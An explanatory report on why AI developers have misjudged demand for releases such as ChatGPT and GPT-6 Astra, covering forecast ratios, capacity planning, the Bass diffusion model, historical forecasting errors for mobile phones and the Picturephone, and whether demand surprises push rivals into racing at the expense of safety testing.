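# Why AI developers misjudge demand for their releases, and how surprise demand affects racing

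## What do developers forecast before a release, and what would it mean for a surprise to drive racing?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and some of its employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to an account that Willison (2023) quotes, but ChatGPT had a million users within five days.

Demand has also exceeded developers' preparations at later launches. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped selling new subscriptions to its $200-a-month plan because it could not serve everyone who wanted its new model, GPT-6 Astra, as Osmonbekov reported in *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* (2026). Such surprises matter for AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, if they lead a developer's rivals to hurry and spend less time on testing. Finding out whether they do requires knowing what the developers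 expected, which is hard to determine.

### Guesses, capacity plans and launch language

People call at least three different things a forecast: a stated guess, a capacity plan and the public framing of a launch.

A stated guess is a figure that someone gives before a release for its uptake, meaning how many people or firms will use the product, and how much, in a given period. The ChatGPT betting pool barely counts as one, because the story comes from a single employee, only the highest bet is public, and bets among colleagues may not match what the people running the launch expected. Memories are even weaker evidence. John Schulman, one of the researchers behind ChatGPT, later recalled expecting it to gain a following but not mainstream popularity, in remarks collected by Willison (2025). His recollection implies that he underestimated demand, but not by how much. Company targets also need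 careful reading, since managers may set them high to push staff or impress investors.

A capacity plan is the amount of use a developer prepares to serve, which can differ from the amount it expects. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told a conference in May 2026 that the company was short of computing power because it had tried to plan for tenfold growth a year and had seen eightyfold, according to VentureBeat. In February, he had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic was deliberately buying less computing power than it would need if tenfold growth continued. If he bought enough for a trillion dollars of revenue and only $800 billion came in, he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. The February remark was about capacity for 2027 and the May remark about growth in early 2026, so they do not contradict each other. They show that a company can run short without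 having underestimated demand. It may have seen the demand as a real possibility and declined to risk bankruptcy by preparing for it.

The language a developer uses to present a launch can be a poor guide to the demand it expects. OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT as a free "research preview" to gather feedback on the model's strengths and weaknesses, and gave no figure for expected use. In that case the modest language probably did reflect modest expectations, since many employees did not even notice the launch. The language was a worse guide for Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, announced it as the start of the era of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work). The company at first let in only a handful of business customers so that it could add capacity, but about a week later it still had to pause sign-ups. The shortage would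 be hard to explain if the announcement had reflected a forecast of enormous demand.

### What counts as uptake

Even when a developer has made a forecast, checking it requires a measure of actual demand. Developers and journalists mostly use sign-ups, weekly users and run-rate revenue, which measure different things.

Sign-ups include accounts that people open and never touch again, so they can far exceed actual use. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023) reports that an average of 4% of ordinary accounts on Gettr, a social network, were active on any given day. Gettr had trouble holding people's attention, so that figure is a poor guide to chatbots. The share of accounts in use can vary widely between products, even for the same people. In a group of verified users with accounts on both Gettr and Twitter, 10% were active daily on Gettr and 69% on Twitter.

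OpenAI counted more than 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users (people who use it at least once in seven days) in December 2026, of whom more than 100 million, or roughly one in twelve, pay for a subscription, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. The count doesn't measure how much each person uses ChatGPT. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) tracked web use in a sample of households and found that ChatGPT sessions per household tripled between October 2024 and July 2025. The paper attributes 65.5% of the increase to more households using ChatGPT, 14.9% to more sessions in each household that used it, and 19.6% to the combination of the two. This means the share of households using ChatGPT rose about 2.3-fold and sessions per using household rose about 1.3-fold, which together multiply to the threefold increase. A forecaster who correctly predicted how many households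 would use ChatGPT, but expected each to use it as much as before, would still have planned for too few servers.

Astra makes this problem worse because it can operate a computer for the user and, as OpenAI warned, can use up a subscriber's allowance faster than the previous flagship. The $200 plan also allows twenty times the use of the tier below it, so a modest number of its subscribers can fill a data centre.

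Run-rate revenue is the revenue of a recent short period scaled up to a full year. OpenAI and Anthropic both multiply four weeks of revenue by 13, and Anthropic adds monthly subscriptions multiplied by 12, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*. By August 2026, the result was over $40 billion for OpenAI and a reported $65 billion for Anthropic (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). The two figures are not directly comparable because the companies count sales through cloud computing partners differently. When a customer buys a dollar's worth of AI use through a partner, OpenAI books its 20-cent share and Anthropic books the whole dollar, people familiar with the matter told Semafor. Only part of the sales go through partners, so the effect on the totals is smaller than this example suggests. A source quoted in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's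 revenue chasm, explained* (2026) thought that OpenAI's method would reduce Anthropic's figure by 6 to 10%, which would leave Anthropic about $19 billion to $21 billion ahead.

These measures have no fixed relationship to one another. A product can gain users without gaining revenue if the new users are all on the free tier, or gain revenue with few new users if existing customers use it more. The period also matters. First-week and first-year users are two points on an adoption curve, and researchers who study diffusion models (mathematical descriptions of how a new product spreads through a population) have found that this curve can take many shapes.

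### The forecast ratio

With a forecast and an outcome in the same unit and for the same period, one can compute

forecast ratio = actual uptake ÷ forecast uptake.

A ratio above 1 means that the developer underestimated demand.

Dividing actual demand by forecast demand shows the strain on a developer better than subtracting one from the other. Suppose a small developer expects 100,000 users and gets 600,000, while a large one expects 50 million and gets 50.5 million. Both are off by half a million users. The small developer's ratio is 6, so it needs six times the machines it planned for. The large developer's ratio is 1.01, so it needs 1% more, which it probably has standing idle.

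A plain average of the ratios of actual to expected users can suggest a habit of guessing low where there is none. If the small developer's next product draws 100,000 users where it expected 600,000, its two errors are equally large in opposite directions, but the ratios, 6 and 1/6, average about 3.1. The logarithms of those ratios average zero. A test for bias should therefore use the average of the logarithms or the median ratio.

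Planned and actual growth have to be compared over the same period, as Anthropic's early 2026 shows. Anthropic grew at an annualised rate of eightyfold in the first quarter, meaning that it would grow eightyfold in a full year if that pace continued. The title of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*, is therefore wrong, as the article's own first paragraph makes clear. The fourth root of 80 is about 3, so Anthropic roughly tripled in the quarter, which fits You and Bye's figures. Its plan for tenfold growth over the year, spread evenly, implies growth of about 1.8-fold in a quarter. The forecast ratio at the end of March was therefore about 3 ÷ 1.8, or 1.7, and would reach 8 only if the first quarter's pace lasted all year. A company that needs 70% more computing power than it planned for is still in real difficulty, though the error is far smaller than eightfold.

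Shortages, by contrast, make the measured ratio too low. Once a developer pauses sign-ups or tightens usage limits, its figures leave out the demand it couldn't meet. The ratio for a launch that hit its capacity limit is therefore best read as a minimum.

### Why capacity has to come first

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. Some of it goes to inference, which is running a finished model to serve users. Some goes to capability research, which is training stronger models and running the many experiments that come before a training run. Some goes to safety research, in which staff study how models misbehave, test them and try to correct them. Developers can use the same chips for all three.

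Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly equally between R&D and inference. The year before, research had the larger share. Drawing on press reports, Epoch AI puts spending at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute, the last of which is a cost spread over several years. None of these figures separates safety research from other research, so outsiders can see whether research as a whole grew or shrank, but not which kinds of research were cut.

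Amodei told Patel that a data centre takes a year or two to build or reserve, so a developer must decide that far ahead how much demand it will be able to meet. In his account, the developer chooses its total compute, and demand then determines how that compute is split between training and inference. He illustrated this with invented round numbers. A company spends $100 billion a year on compute, half for training and half for inference, and the inference half supports $150 billion of revenue, leaving a profit of $50 billion. If demand is 40% above plan, inference takes $70 billion of the compute, training is left with $30 billion, and profit rises to $110 billion. If demand is 40% below plan, training gets $70 billion and the company loses $10 billion.

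That slightly overstates the case, because developers have some control over the split. OpenAI paused sign-ups rather than let customers decide it, and a developer can also raise prices or ration use. The total is not completely fixed either. In May 2026 Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis built by Elon Musk's xAI, and gained access to 220,000 chips within the month. New buildings take a year or two, but a rival's spare capacity can arrive much sooner if the rival is willing to sell. Even so, developers can still run short of compute. OpenAI had to turn away paying customers in 2026, even though its available compute had grown more than ninefold between 2023 and 2025.

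### From a surprise to a race

Racing means developing or releasing faster, or with less care, than a developer would choose without rivals. Nobody can observe what the developer would have chosen without rivals, so it is hard to tell whether a company that releases a new model every two months is racing or its engineers have become quicker at their work.

Two things that outsiders can sometimes observe are the release cadence, which is the time between one developer's successive major releases, and the testing window, which is the time evaluators have with a near-final model before its release. They can move independently. A developer that goes from a release every eight months to one every four has halved its cadence, but if evaluators had three weeks with the model before and have three weeks now, the testing window is what it was. (Whether three weeks is enough for a stronger model is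 another matter.)

The claim that surprise demand drives racing, and that safety suffers for it, has four links:

1. A developer underestimates demand for its release.
2. The surprise changes what rivals believe.
3. Rivals speed up.
4. Safety work loses time.

The claim needs every link to hold, and any one can fail on its own. If each of the four links held in four cases out of five, given the ones before it, all four would hold in about two cases out of five.

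Developers don't always underestimate demand. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to have a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and got there about seven months late, according to Hess (2026), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*. The AFP story in The Express Tribune, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), puts the goal in early 2026 and attributes the delay to rising competition. ChatGPT had just over 900 million weekly users in February, so the ratio of outcome to target was about 0.9. This was a small miss, and against a target rather than a forecast, but such shortfalls attract less notice than a website that crashes under unexpected demand. The apparent pattern of underestimation may therefore be a selection effect, which arises when people notice and count only some of the cases.

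Demand that surprises a developer changes its rivals' beliefs only if it surprises them too, and a rival may have expected it. A rival may also attribute the success to the other firm's brand or timing and learn little about its own prospects. In models of racing, the belief that matters is about the prize, which is how much more the leader gains than the other developers. High demand could mean a larger prize or a market with room for several firms.

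Rivals who do change their minds may be unable to speed up, because they too ordered their compute a year or two ago and may already have been going as fast as they could. They could also respond by cutting prices or advertising more, neither of which brings a model out sooner.

Finally, a developer can release a model sooner without cutting safety work, for example by shortening training or by hiring more evaluators and running their tests in parallel. Amodei has acknowledged that Anthropic struggles to reconcile safety with commercial pressure (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI*). This is evidence that the pressure exists, but it does not show how much testing the pressure has displaced. Safety work can also suffer without any rival involved, because safety researchers compete with customers for chips when demand takes up compute that the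 developer had set aside for research.

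## How well have people forecast the uptake of new consumer technologies?

Forecasters have made large errors in both directions about new consumer products. In the early 1980s they expected one or two million Americans to have mobile phones by 2000, but about 100 million did. In the late 1960s they expected millions of Americans to have video telephones by 1985, but almost nobody did. Forecasting is hard partly because two products can have nearly identical early sales and end up with very different numbers of users.

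### The Bass model

Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, published the best-known diffusion model in 1969 to describe sales of durable goods. He assumed a fixed group of people who will eventually adopt the product, each of them once. Let F(t) be the share of that group who have adopted by time t. Among those who have not yet adopted, the rate of adoption is

p + qF(t).

Here p stands for independent adoption, by people who would buy the product whatever others did, and q stands for imitation, which raises the rate as more people adopt. At launch F is zero, so the rate is just p. To get the growth of F, multiply this rate by the share of people who are left:

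dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F).

The first factor rises over time and the second falls. When q is larger than p, adoption starts slowly, speeds up and then tails off as the product runs out of new customers, which gives an S-shaped curve. If nobody has adopted at launch, the solution is

F(t) = (1 − x) ÷ (1 + (q/p)x), where x = e^(−(p+q)t).

New adoptions peak at time ln(q/p) ÷ (p + q).

Take a product with p = 0.03 a year, and suppose that the forecaster doesn't know whether q is 0.38 or 0.60. (Marketing researchers often cite 0.03 and 0.38 as averages for past products.) The formula gives these shares of the eventual market:

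| Years after launch | Adopted if q = 0.38 | Adopted if q = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 10.7% |
| 3 | 15% | 21% |
| 5 | 33% | 52% |

In a market of 10 million people, the two cases differ by about 44,000 buyers after one year, a gap that a good review or a late shipment could easily explain. After five years they differ by 1.8 million. A company that wants a factory ready by year five has to decide whether to build it while sales in the two cases would still look much the same.

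In the model, adopters never leave, how much each one uses the product doesn't count, and p and q stay fixed even if the price halves. If customers can cancel a subscription service and differ enormously in how much they use it, its developer also needs to forecast cancellations, usage and the effect of price changes.

### Why early sales are a poor guide to the final market

The example above assumed that the forecaster knew the market's eventual size. Usually that is the main thing they want to find out, and it is even harder to estimate from early data than q.

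Suppose one product will eventually reach a million people and another 10 million. Imitation is equally strong for both (q = 0.4), but the rate of independent adoption (p) is 0.03 in the small market and 0.003 in the large one, so each starts by attracting 30,000 independent adopters a year. After two years, the first has about 87,000 adopters and the second about 91,000, a difference of about 5% even though one market is ten times the size of the other. Market size affects the curve mainly by slowing growth as potential customers run out, which has barely begun to happen in the early years.

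Baek, Farias and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model*, studied how many adoptions a forecaster needs to see to estimate the number of eventual adopters, N. They added randomness to the Bass model and measured error as the squared difference between the estimate and N, divided by N². They proved that after m adoptions, the expected error of any unbiased estimate (one that is right on average) is at least of the order of N²/m³. The expected error can therefore fall below 1 only once m reaches roughly N^(2/3), or about 10,000 adoptions if N is a million.

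A product that spreads almost entirely by imitation doesn't reach N^(2/3) adopters until two-thirds of the time to its sales peak has passed. Imitation makes adoption grow roughly exponentially at first, so the time needed to reach a given number of adopters is proportional to the logarithm of that number, and the logarithm of N^(2/3) is two-thirds of the logarithm of N. Products with more independent adopters, such as the one with p = 0.03, produce enough data sooner.

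Baek and colleagues then tested the theory on Amazon product reviews, which they used as a stand-in for purchases, and found that errors in the estimated market size shrank at about the predicted rate. They also tested a closely related epidemic model on records of flu seasons. Two-thirds of the way to a season's peak, about half of their predictions of the peak's height were off by more than 50%. When they supplied the true size of the affected population, almost 90% of the predictions were within 50%. The strength of contagion was easy to estimate, and nearly all the difficulty came from not knowing how many people it could reach.

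These errors need not cancel out over many forecasts. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, found that nonlinear least squares, the standard way of fitting a Bass model, tends to underestimate the final market. In simulations that resembled real marketing data, it could underestimate the market by 20% and overestimate q, the strength of imitation, by 30%. The simulated products followed the Bass model exactly, so the errors came from the fitting. Early data are too sparse to estimate the model's three unknowns reliably, because a small market with strong imitation fits them about as well as a large market with weaker imitation. The estimated market was often close to the number of people who had already adopted.

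In real data on twelve innovations, Van den Bulte and Lilien found that each 10% rise in recorded adoption came with a rise of roughly 5% in the model's estimate of market size. Someone who refitted the model every year would therefore keep being surprised by demand and revising the forecast upwards. In the six cases where they tried a more flexible model, the estimates drifted more.

The estimated ceiling on adoption can also drift down as later data arrive. Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, examined simulated data and twelve real data sets and found that the direction of the drift depends on the shape of the adoption curve. The estimate falls when adoption has a longer tail of latecomers than the Bass model allows for, which means the early estimates were too high. A forecaster who cannot yet see the tail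 doesn't know whether to adjust an early estimate up or down.

Forecasts based only on past adoption totals can be far off early in a market. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) fitted a Bass model to 33 quarters of data on the total number of home solar buyers and used it to predict adoptions in the next five quarters. The predictions were off by 47% on average, which the paper attributes to the early stage of the market, where the S-shape had not yet appeared. A model of how individual households decide whether to buy now or wait was off by 16%.

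Before a launch there are no sales to fit, so a forecaster has to use data from similar products. Sultan, Farley and Lehmann (1990), in *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models*, compiled 213 applications from 15 articles and related the fitted parameters to the kind of innovation, the country and the estimation method. They also showed how to start from those past values and update them as data on a new product come in. This addresses the problem that Baek and colleagues identified, since their proof covers only unbiased estimates from the product's own adoption data. However, researchers mostly fit diffusion curves to products that spread, because failed products leave little data to fit, so a forecaster who starts from the averages of past applications may be assuming that the new product will succeed.

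A company that regularly releases similar products can use past sales to improve its forecasts. Van Mieghem and Thomas studied over a hundred Dell products and found that the sales histories of earlier ones could improve forecasts for new ones by as much as 9%, according to Kellogg Insight's *How to Predict Demand for Your New Product*. That improvement is worth millions of dollars to Dell, but it is small compared with the errors that companies report for unfamiliar products.

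### How accurate companies' forecasts are

Kenneth Kahn, who studies product development, asked companies how accurate their new-product forecasts had proved one year after launch. The PDMA Handbook of New Product Development's *New Product Forecasting Benchmarks* gives the averages by type of product:

| Type of new product | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cost improvement (the same product at a lower cost) | 72% |
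| Product improvement | 65% |
| Line extension (a new variant of an existing product) | 63% |
| Market extension (an existing product for new customers) | 54% |
| New category entry (new to the company but not to the world) | 47% |
| New to the world | 40% |

Forecast accuracy averaged 58% overall. If accuracy means, as it commonly does, 100% minus the error as a percentage of actual sales, then a typical forecast for a new-to-the-world product was off by 60% of actual sales. The forecast ratio (actual sales divided by forecast sales) would then be 2.5 if the company guessed low and about 0.6 if it guessed high.

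Those figures come from managers' own reports, and managers may remember their forecasts as more accurate than they were. The samples were also small. Only 29 respondents gave a figure for cost improvements, and their answers had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, so some companies forecast badly even in the easiest category. Still, it makes sense that accuracy falls most where the customers are new, because a company that already serves a market knows its customers. By this scheme, ChatGPT in 2022 was close to a new-to-the-world product, whereas GPT-6 Astra was an improvement to a product with about a billion users, so OpenAI should have found Astra's demand easier to predict.

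Fifteen years after Kahn published his figures, *The State of New-Product Forecasting* (Kahn and Chase, 2018), a survey of 100 companies, still described the area as problematic.

The averages do not show whether companies more often forecast too high or too low. *Behavioral reasons for new product failure* gives some evidence on this, finding that overconfident decision makers were more likely to forecast too many sales. The link was explained entirely by decisions that reduced demand, notably setting high prices, which put customers off and left sales short of the forecast. This complicates any comparison of forecasts with outcomes, because a company's choice of price partly determines the demand it is trying to predict.

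### Mobile phones and the forecast of 900,000

The most famous underestimate is a forecast that the US would have 900,000 mobile-phone subscribers by 2000. Sheldon Hochheiser, a historian at the IEEE History Center, attributes it to a 1983 study by the consultancy McKinsey for AT&T, then the dominant American telephone company. He writes in IEEE-USA InSight that the US passed 900,000 subscribers in 1987 and had 109 million in 2000. The actual number in 2000 was therefore about 121 times the forecast.

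Writers disagree about where the 900,000 forecast came from. Sheth and Sisodia, two marketing professors writing about ten years after the forecast, credited it to Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm. *The Development of Cellular Phones* also calls it AT&T's prediction. WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* names McKinsey but moves the date to 1980. *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market*, from the newsletter So What?, turns it into a forecast for the whole world. A world forecast of 900,000 would have been too low by a factor of over 550, since the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimated in 1999 that there would be more than half a billion mobile users worldwide by the end of that year.

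Hochheiser's version is probably the best, since he is a professional historian of the subject and the two attributions to AT&T that look earlier could name the client instead of the consultant. Others in the industry made similar forecasts, so the size of the error doesn't depend on who wrote the study. In early 1984 Donald Porter, the marketing director of a telephone company, predicted over 2 million American subscribers by the end of the century. The claim seemed boastful at the time, according to RCR Wireless' *25 Years* (2008), but was too low by a factor of about 50.

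Limited supply and high early prices help explain such low forecasts. Before cellular networks, the Bell System had so few radio channels that it rationed mobile service to 40,000 subscribers and kept a long waiting list. In New York City, 2,000 subscribers shared twelve channels and typically waited half an hour to place a call. A forecast based on the number of existing users would therefore have reflected limited supply rather than demand. A portable phone cost $4,000 in 1983, and the early forecasts may have been reasonable at that price. But by the mid-1990s a basic one cost less than $100, and many dealers gave phones away to people who signed a contract.

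Short-range forecasts were more accurate, though they also seem to have been too low. Chicago, the first American city with a commercial cellular network, was projected to have 7,000 to 10,000 subscribers in the first year, but 4,000 to 5,000 people ordered the service within about a week, according to RCR Wireless' *Cellular licenses*.

Analysts still underestimated the growth of US cellular service after ten years of data. By late 1993 the US had more than 13 million subscribers, and analysts forecast 25 million by 1997, according to RCR Wireless' *15 Years of Cellular Service Shows What Has Changed and What Hasn't* (1999). That implies average growth of about 18% a year. By Sheth and Sisodia's figures, the industry had just grown by 46% in a year, so the analysts were assuming that growth would slow sharply and almost immediately. The number of subscribers passed 60 million by early 1999.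 Whether or not the analysts used a fitted curve, their mistake resembles the one that Van den Bulte and Lilien found in such curves, which put the ceiling too close to the current number of adopters.

Because AT&T expected little demand for cellular phones, it let its cellular licences go to the new regional telephone companies when the government broke it up in 1984. In the 1990s, AT&T paid about $12 billion for McCaw Cellular to get back into the business.

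### The Picturephone and other forecasts that were too high

AT&T had earlier made the opposite mistake with the Picturephone, a telephone with a screen, which it showed at the 1964 World's Fair in New York. Forecasters predicted that 100,000 would be in use by 1975. In 1969 the Institute for the Future predicted in a study for AT&T that there would be 3 million in the US by 1985, with revenue of $5 billion. The Picturephone had very few customers.

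These details come from *Megamistakes* (1989), a book on failed technology forecasts by Steven Schnaars, a marketing professor, which *Quote dump for Megamistakes* excerpts. AT&T had some evidence of demand, because it had installed the system at the chemical company Union Carbide as a test, and the company loved it. In Schnaars's view, people found the picture amusing but did not need it for ordinary calls and would not pay much more to have it. A trial in which somebody else pays for the equipment is weak evidence of what users would pay themselves.

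Forecasters also expected the fax machine to catch on sooner than it did. In 1968, when businesses used about 4,000 machines for correspondence, one executive predicted that sales would climb to 500,000 units within a few years. But the machines were expensive and slow, and sales reached nearly 300,000 a year only in 1987, after prices had fallen and performance had improved. An investor who backed the 1968 forecast could have gone bankrupt despite being right about the product. Video calls also became routine, as the Picturephone's promoters expected, but decades later than they predicted and on phones and computers rather than on the Picturephone.

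Other products that did worse than forecast had less lasting influence. In 1972 forecasters expected Goodyear's moving pavements to be a $6 billion business in the 1980s. In 1984 most analysts expected sales of the computerphone, a desk telephone combined with a personal computer, to grow fast, but within a year shops could hardly sell it. More recently, the Segway scooter and 3D television fell well short of their makers' hopes.

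Schnaars went through dozens of sources from the 1960s onwards, including corporate studies, business magazines and books by professional futurists, and found that only about 20% of the forecasts proved accurate, according to *Flawed Forecasts*, The Christian Science Monitor's 1989 review of his book. An earlier article by Schnaars and Conrad Berenson had put the share at fewer than one in four, according to Influencer Relations' *No Alternative To Megamistakes*. Most of the errors were overestimates. Schnaars called most forecasts for growth markets "grossly optimistic", and thought that forecasters had fallen in love with the technology and neglected to ask who would buy it and at what price.

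Schnaars made one exception, for computers. Even boastful predictions about them came true, such as one in 1962 that businessmen would carry personal computers in their pockets by the 1980s (he counted laptops and other portables as near enough). He thought this was because computer costs fell and performance rose steadily for decades, which kept opening up larger markets, whereas change in other industries was slower and more erratic.

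### Bias or wide error

Schnaars's sample probably makes forecasters look more optimistic than they generally were. He studied published forecasts of growth markets, and a magazine has little reason to print a prediction that a new product will sell poorly. Companies' internal forecasts may have been more cautious, like the 900,000 figure.

The stories about underestimates have the opposite selection effect. A low forecast becomes famous only if the product takes off. If McKinsey had told another client in 1983 that computerphones would sell badly, it would have been right, and nobody would retell the story. Sheth and Sisodia were writing about the success of mobile phones and had reason to stress how surprising it was, but they still called a wild underestimate of a new technology a "rare instance".

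A single large underestimate can dominate the average ratio of actual to forecast uptake. If nine products reach only a fifth of their forecast uptake and the tenth reaches 121 times its forecast, as mobile phones did, the average ratio is about 12 and the median is 0.2. Demand can fall short of a forecast by at most 100% but can exceed it by any amount, so the largest and most memorable surprises will tend to be hits even if most forecasters are too optimistic.

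There is therefore much stronger evidence that forecasts miss by wide margins than that they err mostly in one direction. The evidence suggests that forecasts made before launch tend to be too optimistic, but it comes largely from Schnaars's selected sample and from research on overconfident managers. Underestimates are more likely for technologies whose costs keep falling and for products that are already spreading fast, where a fitted curve tends to level off too soon. Popular AI products are already spreading fast, and they run on computers, the one industry where Schnaars found that the optimists had been right. The Picturephone is therefore a doubtful guide to demand for them, and the general tendency to overestimate demand may not apply.

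## How far did demand for AI releases exceed what their makers expected?

Several AI releases between 2022 and 2026 drew more users than their developers could serve, but only for ChatGPT are there public forecasts with numbers in them. Most of OpenAI's staff guessed that it would get tens of thousands of users at most, and it had a million within five days. The developers of two other releases, OpenAI's image generator and the Chinese model Kimi K3, said that demand had exceeded their expectations, but they gave no figures for what they had expected. For the rest, the public evidence is a shortage of capacity. (Anthropic's plan for tenfold growth in 2026 also had a number, but it was for the whole company.)

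| Release | What the developer expected | What happened | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Most staff guesses were 10,000 to 50,000 users; OpenAI had capacity for 100,000 | A million users within five days | 20 to 100 for those guesses |
| ChatGPT Plus, November 2023 | Unknown | OpenAI paused new $20 subscriptions | Unknown |
| DeepSeek's app, January 2025 | Unknown | It topped Apple's US chart of free apps, and DeepSeek limited registrations | Unknown |
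| ChatGPT's image generator, March 2025 | Growth like that after an earlier image generator, DALL-E 3 | 100 million sign-ups in the first week | Above 1, size unknown |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Unknown | OpenAI warned of possible disruption within a week | Unknown |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Less demand than it got, according to its developer | The developer paused new subscriptions within days | Above 1, size unknown |
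| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Enough demand to justify a staged release | OpenAI paused new $200 subscriptions for almost three weeks | Unknown |

### ChatGPT

Three published accounts describe how many users OpenAI's staff expected ChatGPT to attract. An article in The Atlantic, which Willison quotes, describes a betting pool in which the highest guess for the first week was 100,000. Karen Hao, who co-wrote that article, reports in her book *Empire of AI* (2025) that staff bet on the number of users by the end of the launch weekend, and that their guesses ran from thousands to tens of thousands. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) describes a poll on Slack, a workplace chat program, in which most guesses fell between 10,000 and 50,000. When somebody suggested a million, colleagues called that wildly optimistic.

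The accounts conflict, since 100,000 cannot have been the highest guess if somebody guessed a million. The betting pool and the Slack poll may have been separate events, or the million may have been a passing remark that nobody counted as a bet. Hao's two versions also give different periods, but this hardly matters because OpenAI launched ChatGPT on a Wednesday, so the weekend ended on the fifth day, about when the millionth user arrived. The Verge gives no period for its poll. It also later calls the million OpenAI's most ambitious "target", although colleagues had dismissed the suggestion.

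None of the three accounts is strong evidence by itself. The Atlantic relied on a single employee for the betting pool, and Hao's book is not independent of an article she co-wrote. The Verge interviewed four people who had worked on ChatGPT but does not identify who described the poll. Still, in all three accounts, most guesses were in the tens of thousands or lower.

How far demand exceeded the forecast depends on whose guess is used. A million users is 20 times a guess of 50,000 and 100 times a guess of 10,000. It is ten times the highest bet in The Atlantic's account and equal to the highest guess in The Verge's. The typical guess is the fairest basis for judging the staff as a group, because when enough people guess, someone will come close to almost any outcome.

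The staff were guessing how many people would use ChatGPT, whereas the million was a count of sign-ups, according to Fortune (2022), which credited the figure to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. People needed an account to use ChatGPT at the time, so the two numbers should have been close in the first week. In *How popular is ChatGPT?*, the research group AI Impacts traced the same figure to a tweet by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The group noted that Altman had an incentive to promote the product but saw no strong reason to doubt the number. Demand was probably higher than a million, since users in Japan crashed the site within hours of the launch and many later visitors were told that ChatGPT was at capacity.

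According to Hao's book, OpenAI set up capacity for 100,000 users just to be safe, at least twice as many as most staff guessed in the Slack poll. A million sign-ups was ten times the number OpenAI had prepared for, though sign-ups are only a rough guide to the load on the servers.

More chips alone would not have solved the problem. Brockman recalled in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that the login system became a big bottleneck. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a podcast published by OpenAI (2025) that the company ran out of database connections as well as GPUs, the chips that run its models.

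The decisions of OpenAI's leaders suggest they did not expect a hit either. According to a Forbes report that Willison quotes, they shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 to work on more specialised tools, and revived it after those tools failed to catch on inside the company. Turley said on BG2Pod, a technology podcast, that ChatGPT was a demo OpenAI meant to wind down after a month. He also told The Verge that he would not have launched it just before a holiday if he had known how big it would be.

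Brockman told Stratechery in 2026 that he saw the launch as a way to get the infrastructure working before GPT-4, a stronger model that OpenAI had already trained and would release in March 2023. He expected GPT-4 to be the one that took off. He was speaking in hindsight, but he had said the same since at least November 2023, when Business Insider quoted a post in which he said the team had expected the real excitement to come with GPT-4.

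If Brockman is right, OpenAI's leaders mainly misjudged the timing. They expected a chatbot to become very popular, but a few months later and with a better model. Their forecast ratio would therefore have been far higher for ChatGPT's first week than for its first year. A rival that knew only about the first week could easily overestimate how badly OpenAI had misjudged the market.

OpenAI's staff continued to underestimate ChatGPT after the launch, even though they could see how many people were using it. Turley remembered wondering on the first day whether the dashboard was broken. On the third day he accepted that ChatGPT was going viral but was sure that interest would die off, and by the fourth he thought it would change the world. But Andrew Mayne, who hosted the OpenAI podcast, remembered Altman telling staff at the Christmas party, several weeks after the launch, that interest would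 die down. Mayne thought that everyone there felt the same way. This was a reasonable expectation, since a few weeks of data can look much the same for a fad as for a lasting product.

### The claim of 100 million users in two months

The most widely repeated figure about ChatGPT's growth, 100 million monthly active users in January 2023, was estimated by the bank UBS, not OpenAI. *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023) reported the estimate in February 2023. UBS used data from Similarweb, which estimates website traffic. AI Impacts looked for the origin of the claim and found that the news reports all seemed to lead back to Similarweb.

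At about the same time, The New York Times published a much lower figure, citing two people with knowledge of the data who said ChatGPT had more than 30 million users after two months and roughly five million visits a day. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, considered this much more reliable than the 100 million figure, because Similarweb gets some of its data from browser extensions. The Verge also used the lower figure in a 2024 retrospective on the launch. AI Impacts provisionally accepted the 100 million figure, but noted claims that it was inferred from other data, such as total visits, and might be too high.

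As a rough check, five million visits a day comes to about 155 million in a 31-day month. That averages about one and a half visits per person if 100 million different people used ChatGPT that month, or about five if 30 million did. The lower average is possible for a novelty that many people tried once, but the higher one seems more likely for a product that was already becoming a habit for some. However, the newspaper's sources did not define "users", so the two user figures may not count the same thing.

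*Building, launching, and scaling ChatGPT Images* (Orosz, 2025) reports that ChatGPT took about a year to reach 100 million weekly users. This doesn't establish when it reached 100 million monthly users, which could have happened much earlier. Someone who used ChatGPT once in January 2023 would count as a monthly user for January but as a weekly user for only one week.

The claim that ChatGPT set a record is weaker still. According to AI Impacts, it began with a UBS analyst's remark, "We cannot remember an app scaling at this pace", which journalists then reported as a record. AI Impacts found that Pokémon GO, a mobile game released in 2016, had grown substantially faster. But the game had months of publicity before its release, while AI Impacts found no news articles about ChatGPT from before its launch. The research took only a day or two, and AI Impacts warned that it probably contained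 some mistakes.

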